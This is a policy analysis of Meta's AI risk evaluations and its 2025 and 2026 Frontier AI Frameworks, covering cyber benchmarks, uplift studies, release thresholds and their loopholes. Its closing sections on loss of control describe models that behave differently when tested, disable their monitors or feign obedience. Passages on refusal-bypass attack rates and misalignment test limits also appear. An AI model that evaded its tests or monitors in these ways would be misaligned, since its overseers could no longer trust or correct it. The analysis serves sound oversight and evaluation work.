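The second edition was also the first to test hacking ability directly. Bhatt and colleagues randomly generated small programs of about 100 lines, each with a security flaw, so that no model could have memorised the answers. They then asked models for an input that would exploit the flaw. A full solution scored 1.0, but most models scored 0 on the "buffer overflow" tests, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that current models were unlikely to change much for attackers or defenders.

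Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) repeated some of these tests at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown security flaws. They thought Meta had made the task unrealistically hard. Each model had to read a program once and answer without writing out any reasoning, whereas human experts form a guess, try it and adjust. Their system, Project Naptime, let models work this way too, with room to reason, tools for examining and running code, and an automatic check on each attempt.

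The best score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00. On a harder set, about other kinds of memory error, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. The results for GPT-4 Turbo show where the gains came from:

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory errors, with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
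| Memory errors, after removing an unintended shortcut | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflow tests, most of the improvement came from the tools and the room to reason. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt scored 0.20, while a single attempt in Naptime scored 0.71. The gain on memory errors is less impressive than the headline figure makes it look. Better crash detection alone had doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32, and some of the problems had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. With that shortcut removed, Naptime raised the score at twenty attempts from 0.32 to 0.55.

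The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing on the buffer overflow tests, rising from 0.19 to 0.21 at twenty attempts. This suggests that a poor test set-up most underestimates the most capable models, which are the ones that matter most to assess accurately for safety.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do. When it is weak, a low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The score is therefore a minimum for what the model can do, but deciding whether to release the model requires an estimate closer to the maximum. Attackers are not limited to the testers' set-up, and with open weights they can spend months building better tools around a model that Meta can no longer withdraw.

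Glazunov and Brand wrote that small puzzles with a guaranteed flaw are very different from real security research, and that the models of 2024 needed to improve substantially before they could help professionals much. They did not claim that those models were dangerous. So Meta's conclusion was probably right at the time, but its test was too weak to support it.

A month after Naptime, Wan and colleagues at Meta acknowledged that Google had achieved scores up to 20 times higher, but they still ran the same kind of single-prompt test and left better tools for future work. They also added a more realistic test, in which a model could run commands against a practice Windows computer and see the results over 100 rounds. None of the four models passed any challenge that Meta rated high-risk. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous attacks with Llama 3 to be low, but noted that they had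 not tried advanced prompting and that a skilled attacker might do better.

The clearest change came in the 2026 Framework, where Meta says it assesses risk "with maximum elicitation in mind". It tests a model together with the tools "available for the proposed deployment scenario". Those could be the tools in Meta's own product if the release is closed, but they should include anything an outsider could plausibly build if the weights are open.

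### The human study

Wan and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3 405B made people better hackers. Their 62 volunteers were all Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half were technical staff without that expertise, whom the researchers called novices. As a control, each volunteer first spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer using a search engine. They then spent an hour on a different computer using a search engine and an unmoderated version of the model.

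The researchers divided each break-in into four phases: scanning the computer, finding a weakness, getting in and taking full control. Volunteers timed themselves, and a reviewer checked their reports against records of the commands they had typed.

The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%, but none of them completed all four phases in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts). If the model made no difference, a gap at least as large as the novices' would still appear about a third of the time.

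A study this small can miss a lot. For the statistical test that Wan and colleagues used, a standard approximation gives the number of completed phases needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect:

phases needed = 31.4 / (ln r)²

Here r is how many times faster people complete phases with the model, and ln is the natural logarithm. The novices completed 71 phases in total, which gives an r of about 1.9, so the study could reliably detect the model's help only if it nearly doubled their pace. Detecting a 22% improvement would take about 790 completed phases, eleven times as many. These figures are rough because the formula treats every phase as independent, though each volunteer completed several.

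Another problem is that everyone used the model in the second hour. Practice from the first hour could have made the model look more helpful than it was, while time pressure in the second could have made it look less helpful. Randomising who used the model first would have dealt with both. A difference in difficulty between the two computers should not matter much, because half of the volunteers in each group started on one and half on the other.

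Wan and colleagues list these limits and say the study could have detected only large effects. Their finding of "no significant uplift" is accurate, but it is weak evidence that the model was safe to release, since a 22% improvement spread over many attackers could matter a great deal. Both practice computers were also rated easy, so the study provides little evidence about harder targets.

### The 2025 edition

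In the fourth edition, Meta turned to defence. Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) introduces one part of that edition, a benchmark that tests whether AI can repair security bugs. The benchmark contains 136 real bugs that Google's testing service found by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of random input until it crashes.

A bad repair can stop a crash by breaking the feature that crashed, so Meta also put each repaired program through ten more minutes of fuzzing and compared its behaviour with a version that human developers had fixed. On a simpler set of 113 bugs, the models produced repairs that stopped the crash about 60% of the time, but only 5% to 11% passed every check. Even that overstated the models' success, because security experts who examined the twelve passing repairs by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick accepted only five.

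Newer research supports Meta's decision to check more than whether a repair stops the crash. *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a September 2026 test by other researchers in which crash-only checks overstated success by an average factor of 1.83. AI agents also often reproduced the original developers' repairs from memory. The repairs behind AutoPatchBench are public too, so newer models' high scores may partly reflect memorization.

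The other part, CyberSOCEval, tests skills that security staff use when they monitor a company's network. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) developed it with the security company CrowdStrike. It has 609 questions about records of what malicious software did when it ran and 588 about published reports on attackers. A model has to pick every correct option and no wrong ones. Models from five developers got 23% to 34% of the first set right and 43% to 53% of the second. Random guessing would get less than 2% on either.

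Meta used its own Llama models to draft the questions, which may favour Llama, although experts checked every question. Microsoft employees later found a bug in the test's code, and Meta corrected its results. Researchers outside Meta also use the test. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) includes results on the questions about attackers.

These tests are useful to defenders, but they don't show whether a model is too dangerous to release. CyberSecEval still depends on its 2024 tests for that.

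### Whether Meta still relies on it

The 2024 scores are out of date. CyberGym, a newer test, measures whether a model can reproduce a flaw in real software from a description of it. Notes by hugobowne on an Anthropic report list success rates of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 83% for the later Claude Mythos Preview, with one attempt per task. *ExploitGym* tests whether models can turn 898 real flaws into working attacks. The best models succeed on a meaningful share of them, including some in the core of the Linux operating system. A set of 100-line puzzles that GPT-4 Turbo could already solve in 2024 cannot measure the differences between such models.

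In the 2025 Framework, Meta named CyberSecEval as a test it had designed to evaluate cybersecurity risk, but said it had no fixed set of tests. CyberSecEval was a poor match for the dangers described in the same document, which included an AI system that could break into a fully patched company network without human help and one that could find flaws in popular software that a team of experts would need at least a month to find. CyberSecEval used small invented programs and a single practice computer, on which one account had the password "Password123!".

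The corresponding passage of the 2026 Framework no longer mentions CyberSecEval and refers instead to "widely used third party and open source evaluations". Meta's scorecard for Muse Spark, the first model it reported as high risk, features three other tests: CyberGym, CyBench and CyScenarioBench. CyBench, introduced in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. CyScenarioBench is a set of multi-stage attacks that belongs to the security company Irregular.

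CyberSecEval therefore probably has little influence on release decisions now, although Meta may still run parts of it. Replacing it was sensible because the new tests are harder and more realistic, and organisations other than Meta designed them. The drawback is that CyScenarioBench is proprietary, as Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* makes clear. Keeping it private stops developers from training on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test as Google did with CyberSecEval.

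### What it means to publish a test your own models fail

Meta published results that made its own models look bad. Code Llama wrote insecure code and helped with attacks more often than Llama 2 did, CodeLlama-70B refused most harmless requests, and Llama 3 405B wrote insecure code slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo. Meta also published Llama Guard's weak results outside English. Publishing these results counts in Meta's favour. Meta's researchers also cited Google's criticism in their next paper and thanked Microsoft for finding the bug in CyberSOCEval. This suggests that they were honest and wanted to get the answers right.

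The embarrassment was mild, though, because competitors' models failed many of the same tests. Meta could also offer a remedy. In the third edition, Wan and colleagues reported results on insecure code, prompt injection and misuse of code interpreters, then recommended using Code Shield, Prompt Guard and Llama Guard.

At least one bad result led to a change. Three months after the second edition showed models agreeing to misuse code interpreters, Meta released Llama Guard 3 with a new category for such requests. With the filter in place, Llama 3 complied with none of them in Meta's tests, though Wan and colleagues expected real attackers to find ways around it. However, adding a category to an optional filter takes little effort.

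A finding that Llama 3 gave attackers substantial help would have been far more damaging to Meta, because it would have been a reason to withhold the weights. Meta's tests did not find this, but they used weak elicitation and a study that could detect only a very large effect. CyberSecEval is therefore decent evidence that Meta's security researchers are careful, but much weaker evidence of how Meta's leaders would respond to a result that gave them a reason not to release a model.

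## What the 2025 Framework promised

The 2025 Framework explained when dangerous test results would lead Meta to withhold one of its most advanced models or stop developing it. The rules covered only catastrophic risks, and Meta assessed other risks separately.

### Outcomes, threat scenarios and capabilities

The Frontier AI Framework started from six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it described at least one threat scenario, meaning a way someone could use an AI model to help cause it, and gave examples of the enabling capabilities the model would need.

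| Catastrophic outcome | Threat scenarios | Examples of enabling capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Automated break-in to a well-protected company network | A model runs the whole attack on a fully patched network, quickly or for much less than criminals charge | Solving complex hacking-competition tasks as well as a professional |
| Automated attacks through unknown flaws in popular software, before defenders can fix them | A model cheaply finds and exploits flaws that an expert team would need a month or more to find | Finding and exploiting flaws in complex, real code |
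| Widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | A model cheaply runs long scams, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money | Planning in many steps, using websites and tools |
| Spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Small groups gain the ability to do complex scientific work, or can reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures | Doctoral-level knowledge, explaining science to non-experts, reproducing laboratory procedures |
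| Spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known ones, to highly skilled people | A well-resourced group produces such an agent at scale, or makes a medium-impact one as dangerous | Doctoral-level knowledge, using biological design tools |
| Development of new high-impact biological weapons by highly skilled people | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster | Doctoral-level knowledge, using biological design tools |

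Meta included an outcome only if it met four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a path to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently cause the outcome at that scale, with that level of skill or at that cost, using existing tools and resources.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome had occurred.

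The last criterion rules out most harms that build up slowly, such as compulsive use of Instagram.

### What each threshold required

Meta assigned each model to one of three risk thresholds:

| Threshold | What the model would do | Rule | Access and security | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, with a risk that Meta cannot mitigate in the proposed deployment | "Stop development" | A small number of experts, with protection against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Pause, reduce the risk to moderate if possible, and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If there are none, develop the model no further until adequate mitigations exist |
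| High | Give significant uplift (extra help) towards a threat scenario without enabling any | "Do not release" | A core research team, with protection against hacking and theft | Reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | Give no significant uplift | "Release" | Depends on the release strategy | Depends on test results and the release strategy |

The 2025 Framework bars Meta from releasing models at high risk or above, and requires it to stop development as well at critical risk. A common summary wrongly limits the ban on release to critical-risk models. The headline of Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* could leave that impression, although the article also covers high-risk models.

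Meta's own presentation makes the mistake easy to make. The Framework's introduction includes only the promise to stop development, and the ban on releasing high-risk models comes later. The text of the announcement, Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), mentions neither promise, though it does include the sentence "Open sourcing AI is not optional".

The ban on releasing high-risk models probably also covers Meta's own apps, such as Instagram. Although Meta wrote that it would not release such a model "externally", its definition of release includes use in Meta products, and the Framework allows only a core research team to have access to the model.

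Another passage weakens the ban a little. Meta said it would weigh benefits as well as risks in deciding how to develop and release any model below critical risk. That includes high-risk models, which the table bars from release. The table is more specific, so it should prevail, but a manager who wanted to release a high-risk model could cite the other passage.

### An imaginary model

Take an imaginary model, X, whose weights Meta hopes to publish. All the figures here are invented.

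Meta's planners first compare a new model with similar existing models to predict what it will be able to do. If they expect it to be much more capable than current models, they bring experts together to look for new ways people could misuse it.

Meta then tests an early version of X for the enabling capabilities. Suppose it lacks the knowledge that would let an unskilled group do complex biological work. After more training, a later version has all the capabilities on the list, so Meta examines it more closely.

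The next step might be an uplift study. One group of novices gets textbooks, the internet, existing AI models and X, while a control group gets everything except X. Both attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills. In the control group 10% succeed, compared with 35% of those with X:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate of the control group = 35% − 10% = 25 percentage points

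Experts at Meta discuss whether this is significant, and senior managers approve the final assessment. If they decide it is, the model is high risk and Meta cannot release it without reducing the risk.

Meta's examples of mitigations are further training, filters against misuse, blocking users by sanctions list or location, and a staged release that gives others time to prepare. If these cut X's uplift to 2 points, Meta could offer X in its apps. But the filters and location blocks would not apply to a downloaded copy, and whoever downloaded it could undo the training. Meta said its tests would account for how it planned to release a model, so X should still count as high risk if Meta wants to publish the weights.

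Now suppose X is more capable, and no unskilled group could carry out the scenario without it. If Meta can't mitigate the risk, X is critical. Meta pauses development and looks for any other barrier that would prevent the catastrophe, such as the difficulty of obtaining restricted materials. If it finds none, the pause continues until it has adequate mitigations.

### When a rival's model gives the same help

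Before Meta decides what to do about model X, a rival could release model Y, which gives novices exactly the same help. Under Meta's definition, a model is critical only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Attackers could use either model if the other did not exist, so neither meets this definition, even though each is enough to carry out the scenario.

X then becomes moderate risk rather than high risk, because Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. The control group can now use Y and does as well as the group with X, so X's uplift is zero. A high-risk rating would still have prevented X's release, but the rule for moderate risk is "Release", so Meta could release X even though X has not changed.

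Meta could even drop the outcome from its list. It said it might remove outcomes that no longer met its criteria, and once Y is available, a weapon that unskilled groups can make with existing tools is no longer "net new". (In 2026 Meta changed this criterion to exclude general-purpose AI from the comparison.)

Critics noticed the problem within days. The Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for binding AI safety rules, asked whether a model would still "uniquely" enable a scenario if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same. The Effective Altruism Forum post *meta frontier ai framework* described the words "existing AI models" as a loophole that could let Meta deploy a dangerous model if a similar one was already available.

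There is a reasonable argument for comparing a new model with what already exists. If anyone can already download a comparable model, withholding the new one deprives honest users of its benefits and does little to stop attackers. Other companies have used this argument too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the companies consider competitors' practices when judging their own safeguards.

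The argument is much weaker if Y is closed, because publishing X's weights would give attackers the same abilities without the controls that Y's developer has. A careful tester would compare X with Y as people can use it, with its safeguards in place, but Meta did not specify this.

Comparing each model with the best existing one can also hide a large total increase. Suppose six companies in turn each release a model that raises novices' success rate by five points over the last. The rate climbs from 10% to 40%, yet each company can truthfully report an uplift of only five points. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, describes this as a "shifting goalpost". Anthropic avoided it by comparing its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI by using the tools of 2021. The Forum warns that a fixed year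 may become too inflexible over time and treats the choice of baseline as an open question. A fixed year seems safer for open weights, because a company can't take them back.

### No numbers, and managers who decide

Meta gave no figure for how much uplift is "significant" because, it said, the science of testing was not yet good enough to provide one. It also gave no figure for how well a model must perform on the enabling capabilities before closer testing begins. Moderate risk, the level to which mitigations must reduce risk, means only that the uplift is not significant.

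This is a weakness across the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI companies' frameworks typically lack explicit numerical risk thresholds, which are normal in aviation and nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. A few companies were more precise elsewhere. For example, xAI defined the catastrophes it wanted to prevent as those causing more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

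Without numerical thresholds, much depends on the leadership team that makes the final decision. Meta said it would involve outside experts where appropriate, but both they and its own specialists would only advise. In the example, the leadership team could call a 25-point uplift insignificant and release X without clearly breaking any rule. This discretion matters more at Meta than it might elsewhere, because the main complaint about its platforms is that leaders overrode their specialists.

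The tests can also miss a danger. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that companies treat a model's measured abilities as its actual abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their article, which covers five frameworks, but the views are only their own. They point out that Meta acts only if test results show that a model may have reached a threshold. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, Meta will classify the model as moderate risk and release it.

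This had already happened on a small scale with CyberSecEval, when Google's researchers brought out far more ability than Meta's tests had found. Meta addressed the problem in the Framework by saying it would test models with the kinds of tools attackers might add to them, which is a better standard than the single prompts in its 2024 tests. But the Framework referred to tools in "the current ecosystem", and people will keep building new ones long after Meta publishes a model's weights.

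Meta first checks whether a model has all of a scenario's enabling capabilities. The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model that helps with only one important step could therefore be missed. This is partly right. Such a model would not face the tests for critical risk, but Meta could still rate it high risk, because Meta's definition of significant uplift includes a large improvement on a key task.

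### Ways out of the critical level

The Framework also lets Meta move a model from critical to high risk if the company's experts find another barrier to the catastrophe. Meta first adds new threat scenarios to the Framework and tests the model again.

The rule has some logic, because each threat scenario covers only an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. If a model teaches a small group the science behind a weapon but the group still can't get the materials, the model alone doesn't make the weapon possible. The rule is also less of a loophole than it first appears, because the reclassified model would still be high risk, and Meta could resume developing it but not release it.

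However, it lets Meta change the standard after a model has failed it. By definition, a high-risk model does not enable any scenario that Meta considers potentially sufficient for a catastrophe, and X has just enabled one. To call X high risk, Meta would have to decide that the original scenario was not sufficient. It would make that decision with an expensive model on hold, and the Framework did not require approval from outside the company. Meta would then keep improving a model that had already removed one barrier.

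A model might also never reach the critical level, because it qualifies only if Meta can't mitigate its risk "in the proposed deployment context". The Effective Altruism Forum post argued that Meta could avoid stopping development by proposing a narrower deployment, or by pointing to safeguards that would make the model much less useful. For instance, Meta could propose letting only a few trusted partners use the model. That might be a sensible way to keep the public safe, but Meta would still be developing a model that could cause a catastrophe if someone stole it.

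The security rules make theft a bigger worry. Meta promised to protect critical models only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attached no such condition to high-risk models, so its promise was weaker for the most dangerous models. In practice, Meta would probably protect critical models at least as well, since fewer people would have access to them. But protection against a determined government could be very expensive, and under this wording Meta could decide that it cost too much.

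### Missing risks and the question of Llama

The largest omission is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't correct it or shut it down. All of Meta's scenarios involve people misusing a model. In its December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies, METR lists misalignment, loss of control or AI that speeds up AI research among the risks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several others cover. For Meta, it lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

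Meta acknowledged in passing that a deceptive model could make test results unreliable and that automated AI research could make a model more capable. But neither danger could trigger a threshold by itself.

Meta wanted to avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks", and its criteria required a scenario that it could simulate. That requirement is practical, but it can exclude serious risks that no one yet knows how to test for. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with publishing its criteria but note that it never explained why the risks it left out fail to meet them. In its 2026 revision, Meta added loss of control to the risks it covers.

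The Framework was also unclear about which models it covered. According to its introduction, it applied to forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but the definition in its appendix included only models that exceed them. When Meta replaced the Framework in 2026, its list of changes gave the old definition as "exceed".

The difference matters because Meta releases models openly. If the most capable models in the world were closed, and Meta built one that equaled them and published its weights, anyone could for the first time retrain a model of that ability and remove its safeguards. The Framework would not apply under the narrower definition.

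There is no public sign that Meta ever classified a Llama model under the Framework. The Framework covered only forthcoming models, so it did not apply to earlier versions of Llama. Llama 4 Maverick came out two months after the Framework, and in its description of the model Meta mentions testing whether it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and other weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found minimal detail and no numerical results for these tests. It lists safety-framework classifications for the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but none for Maverick.

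Meta may have decided that Maverick was not advanced enough to count, or it may have classified the model without publishing the result. In either case, the release doesn't show that the new rules influenced a decision.

### The case for Meta

Meta still deserves credit for some of this. It had built its AI strategy and much of its public image on open release, and it now put in writing that some models should not be released. The Center for AI Policy called this a "refreshing concession" but added that Meta had already committed at Seoul to setting limits. That commitment did not dictate every detail, so Meta could have banned the release of critical-risk models only, and its critics would have had a harder time showing that it had broken it.

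Meta also published more about its reasoning than most companies. Stelling and colleagues gave it the highest score of the twelve companies both for analysing how a catastrophe could come about (41%) and for describing the outcomes it would not accept (75%). It tied with Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for the top score on promises to halt development (50%), and the assessors called its commitment clear. Their main reservation was that the "uniquely enable" standard is relative to what already exists and not based on the total harm.

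Meta's choice to define thresholds by outcomes is easier to defend. Most companies set theirs by capability, such as the ability to find serious software flaws. Meta objected that people can use the same ability for good or ill, since a model that finds flaws also helps the people who repair them. A capability threshold could therefore hold back a useful model that poses little danger. Meta also expected capabilities to change faster than the disasters worth preventing, so thresholds based on outcomes should last longer.

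Outcomes, however, are harder to test than capabilities. A developer can measure whether a model solves a hacking task, but judging an outcome also requires estimating what attackers would do, what else they would need and whether defenders would stop them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that complete and realistic scenarios can be hard to define and evaluate. Each extra estimate gives a company that wants to release a model another chance to be optimistic. Meta could have judged outcomes without the "uniquely enable" test by asking whether a model made a catastrophe substantially more likely, and it moved towards that standard in 2026.

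The ban on releasing high-risk models is somewhat stronger evidence of careful practice than the mere publication of a framework, because Meta would have to give up a launch to comply. But Meta said in February 2025 that the catastrophic outcomes did not reflect its models' current capabilities, so the ban did not yet require it to withhold any model.

As the Center for AI Policy complained, no American law then required Meta to keep its promises. California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, which is less than Meta's average revenue over three minutes in 2025. They also note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

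## How Meta rewrote the promise in 2026

On 7 April 2026, after fourteen months, Meta replaced the 2025 Framework with the 2026 Framework, which drops the instructions "Stop development" and "Do not release". More models count as dangerous under the new version, but the stated consequence for them is milder.

Meta listed these changes in a log at the end of the document, so readers can find them without comparing the two versions. It was less candid in public the next day, when *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new version "more rigorous" and described the risks and reports Meta had added to it, but left out the two dropped instructions.

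### Which models now reach a threshold

| Threshold | Models covered in 2025 | Models covered in 2026 | 2025 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable a threat scenario, with a risk Meta cannot mitigate in the proposed deployment | The same, plus any model whose continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
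| High | Give significant uplift towards a threat scenario without enabling any | Could substantially contribute to a threat scenario if deployed | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate | Give no significant uplift | Could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | "Release" | "Deploy" |

A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it. That is a much lower bar than uniquely enabling the outcome, which Meta now defines as being the "essential controlling factor".

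Meta widened the critical level so that a model can reach it before the company offers it to anyone, for example because a thief could copy the weights or because the model could act on its own internally. The 2025 table had no row for a model that enabled a threat scenario but whose risk Meta could mitigate. Such a model now counts as high risk.

It is harder to tell whether the high-risk level has widened. Meta says in its log that "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" at both levels, but the 2025 test for high risk was "significant uplift". Whether "a material factor" covers more than "significant uplift" depends on how Meta's managers interpret these two vague phrases.

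The new test also helps with the problem of rival models. If a competitor's model Y gives novices exactly the same help as the imaginary model X, both can be material factors, so Y's existence should no longer excuse X. For cyberattacks, Meta now compares a model with what attackers could do without any frontier AI. But it kept its old definition of an uplift study, in which the control group may use existing AI models such as Y, so X's uplift would still be zero. Meta does not specify whether that result would determine a biological risk rating, so part of the loophole remains.

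Meta also broadened the threat scenarios in some ways and narrowed them in others. In 2025 the first cyber scenario involved breaking into a network with state-of-the-art protection. Now the target needs only the defences typical of its kind, but the attack has to cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta also extended the outcome about high-impact weapons for skilled groups to cover chemical weapons as well as biological ones.

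### How much the rule for high-risk models changed

Meta's 2026 rule for high-risk models, "Deploy with mitigations", is nearly the same in practice as its 2025 rule, "Do not release", though the two sound like opposites. In the same row as the 2025 ban, Meta told its staff to reduce high risk to moderate, and models with moderate risk fell under the rule "Release". Under the 2026 table, Meta may deploy a high-risk model only after it has defined, implemented and validated mitigations that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

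Under either version, Meta could offer model X in its apps once filters had cut its uplift, but should keep the weights private.

The explicit requirement to validate the mitigations is an improvement. Meta also made the label clearer. A model's threshold now describes its risk before mitigations, and Meta assesses the remaining risk separately. A high-risk model therefore keeps that label even after Meta has made it safe enough to launch, which was unclear in 2025. So news that Meta has released a high-risk model no longer shows that it broke its rules.

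Meta gave up a useful default. Under "Do not release", a manager who wanted to launch a model first had to show that it no longer belonged in that row. Under "Deploy with mitigations", everyone expects a launch and debates which safeguards are enough. Outsiders also have a harder time showing that Meta has broken the new rule. Anyone can see that a company has released a model, but judging whether its safeguards were "sufficient" requires test results that may be available only to the company.

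Meta announced the new rules together with its safety report on Muse Spark, the first model it reported as high risk. The timing looks bad because the old rules put high-risk models under the heading "Do not release." But Meta did not need the change to launch Muse Spark, since the old rule already allowed a release once the risk was reduced to moderate. More likely, Meta had to apply an ambiguous rule for the first time and resolved the ambiguity in its own favor.

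### The weaker promise on critical models

The change at the critical level is more serious. The 2025 rule required Meta to pause development and, if no other barrier to the catastrophe remained, to stop until it had adequate mitigations. The 2026 table allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase Meta does not define.

The text below the table is stricter. Meta says there that it will continue only after it has completed its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also concedes that the security such a model needs is incompatible with active development, because development requires many people to work with the model. If Meta follows this passage, a critical rating still means a pause. But the company has removed the word "stop" and left its staff two standards to choose from.

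The security promises became vaguer as well. In 2025 Meta promised that only "a small number of experts" would have access to a critical model, and only a core research team to a high-risk one. It now promises "heightened access controls" for both, without specifying who gets access. It still promises to protect critical models only as far as is commercially practicable.

Meta tightened the rules at this level in one way, by deleting the procedure that let it move a model from critical to high after finding another barrier to the catastrophe. It may still consider barriers such as restricted materials when it assesses risk, but the rules no longer include a step for finding them after a model has failed.

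### The cyber thresholds

The Effective Altruism Forum post *meta frontier ai framework* noted that the framework's first version gave no details on risk assessment. The second version gives many, including numbers.

Meta first tests a model's cyberattack risk with simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and few defences. The model gets ten attempts at each challenge, and Meta counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally treats the model as high risk and does not deploy it before running harder tests.

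This first test is easy to trigger, which is what a warning test should be. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within ten is:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

Setting this to 0.75 gives p ≈ 0.13. So if all the challenges were equally hard, a model that succeeded on only about 13% of its attempts would go on to the harder tests.

The later threshold is much harder to meet. Meta's two examples of high-risk performance are breaking into a simulated company network from start to finish without setting off any alert, and producing a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software. A model that took over the whole network but set off one alert would not match the first example, although real companies do not always respond to alerts in time.

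Meta also described better methods for eliciting a model's capabilities than it had used in CyberSecEval. It will give models suitable tools and a generous allowance of text, test versions that do not refuse requests, and check the records of failed attempts for easily fixed problems. Before publishing a model's weights, it will train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate what an attacker could get it to do. That is the right test for an open release, because attackers can do the same training. Meta will also keep some tests from the staff who train its models so they cannot tune a model to pass them.

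### What the acceptance figures allow

Meta also gave example scores that a model's safeguards and behaviour must reach before Meta accepts the remaining risk. Stelling and colleagues had found no measurable standard for safeguards in any of the twelve frameworks they assessed in 2025, so publishing these scores is real progress, although the scores are lenient.

| Test | Meta's example figure | What a model could do and still pass |
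|---|---|---|
| BioTIER, ordinary requests | At least 80% refusals or safe answers | Answer 20% of the requests unsafely |
| BioTIER, typical attacks on the safeguards | At least 40% refusals or safe answers | Answer 60% unsafely |
| MASK | At least 40% | Fail the honesty test in 60% of cases |
| Agent Misalignment | At most 50% | Misbehave in half of the cases |

BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, includes requests for information that could help someone develop a biological weapon. The second figure is for people who use known tricks to get past a model's refusals. Meta wants 40% safe answers "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical set, which could mean either that 40% of requests must get safe answers whichever trick an attacker uses, or that each trick, tested separately, must fail 40% of the time.

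The second reading is far weaker, because an attacker can try one trick after another. If three tricks each work 60% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, or about 94%

Real tricks often work on the same requests, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 60% and 94%.

Even on the stricter reading, such a model does not seem to qualify as moderate risk. Moderate means that the model could not be a material factor in a catastrophe, and this one might answer most of an attacker's dangerous questions. In Meta's defence, it presents the figures as an illustration and says it may raise them for more capable models. It also requires strong additional evidence that the safeguards resist attack, and it prioritises the topics most likely to cause harm, so the unsafe answers might be less useful to an attacker. But a company that applied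 only the published figures could release a model with quite weak protection.

The other two figures concern loss of control. MASK tests whether a model stays honest under pressure to say something it does not believe. Agent Misalignment tests whether a model acting on someone's behalf turns to harmful behaviour. Both limits apply once a model can complete most software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or can carry out a malicious task alongside its assigned one without leaving any sign.

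Tests like these put models in situations chosen to elicit misbehaviour, so a 50% failure rate does not mean the model misbehaves half the time in ordinary use. A 50% limit is still lenient for an agent that Meta wants people to trust with their email and money. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

### Loss of control

Meta left loss of control out of the 2025 Framework. The 2026 Framework covers it, but only where people have no feasible way to regain control and the AI system can significantly affect the world.

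Meta didn't try to list the disasters that might follow. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually result and looks for failures in the means of control that people have today. It chose two that it thinks it can measure:

- **Testing before deployment fails,** because AI development outpaces the company's tests or because a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested.
- **Monitoring during use fails,** because a model disables its monitors or learns to look obedient while it does something else.

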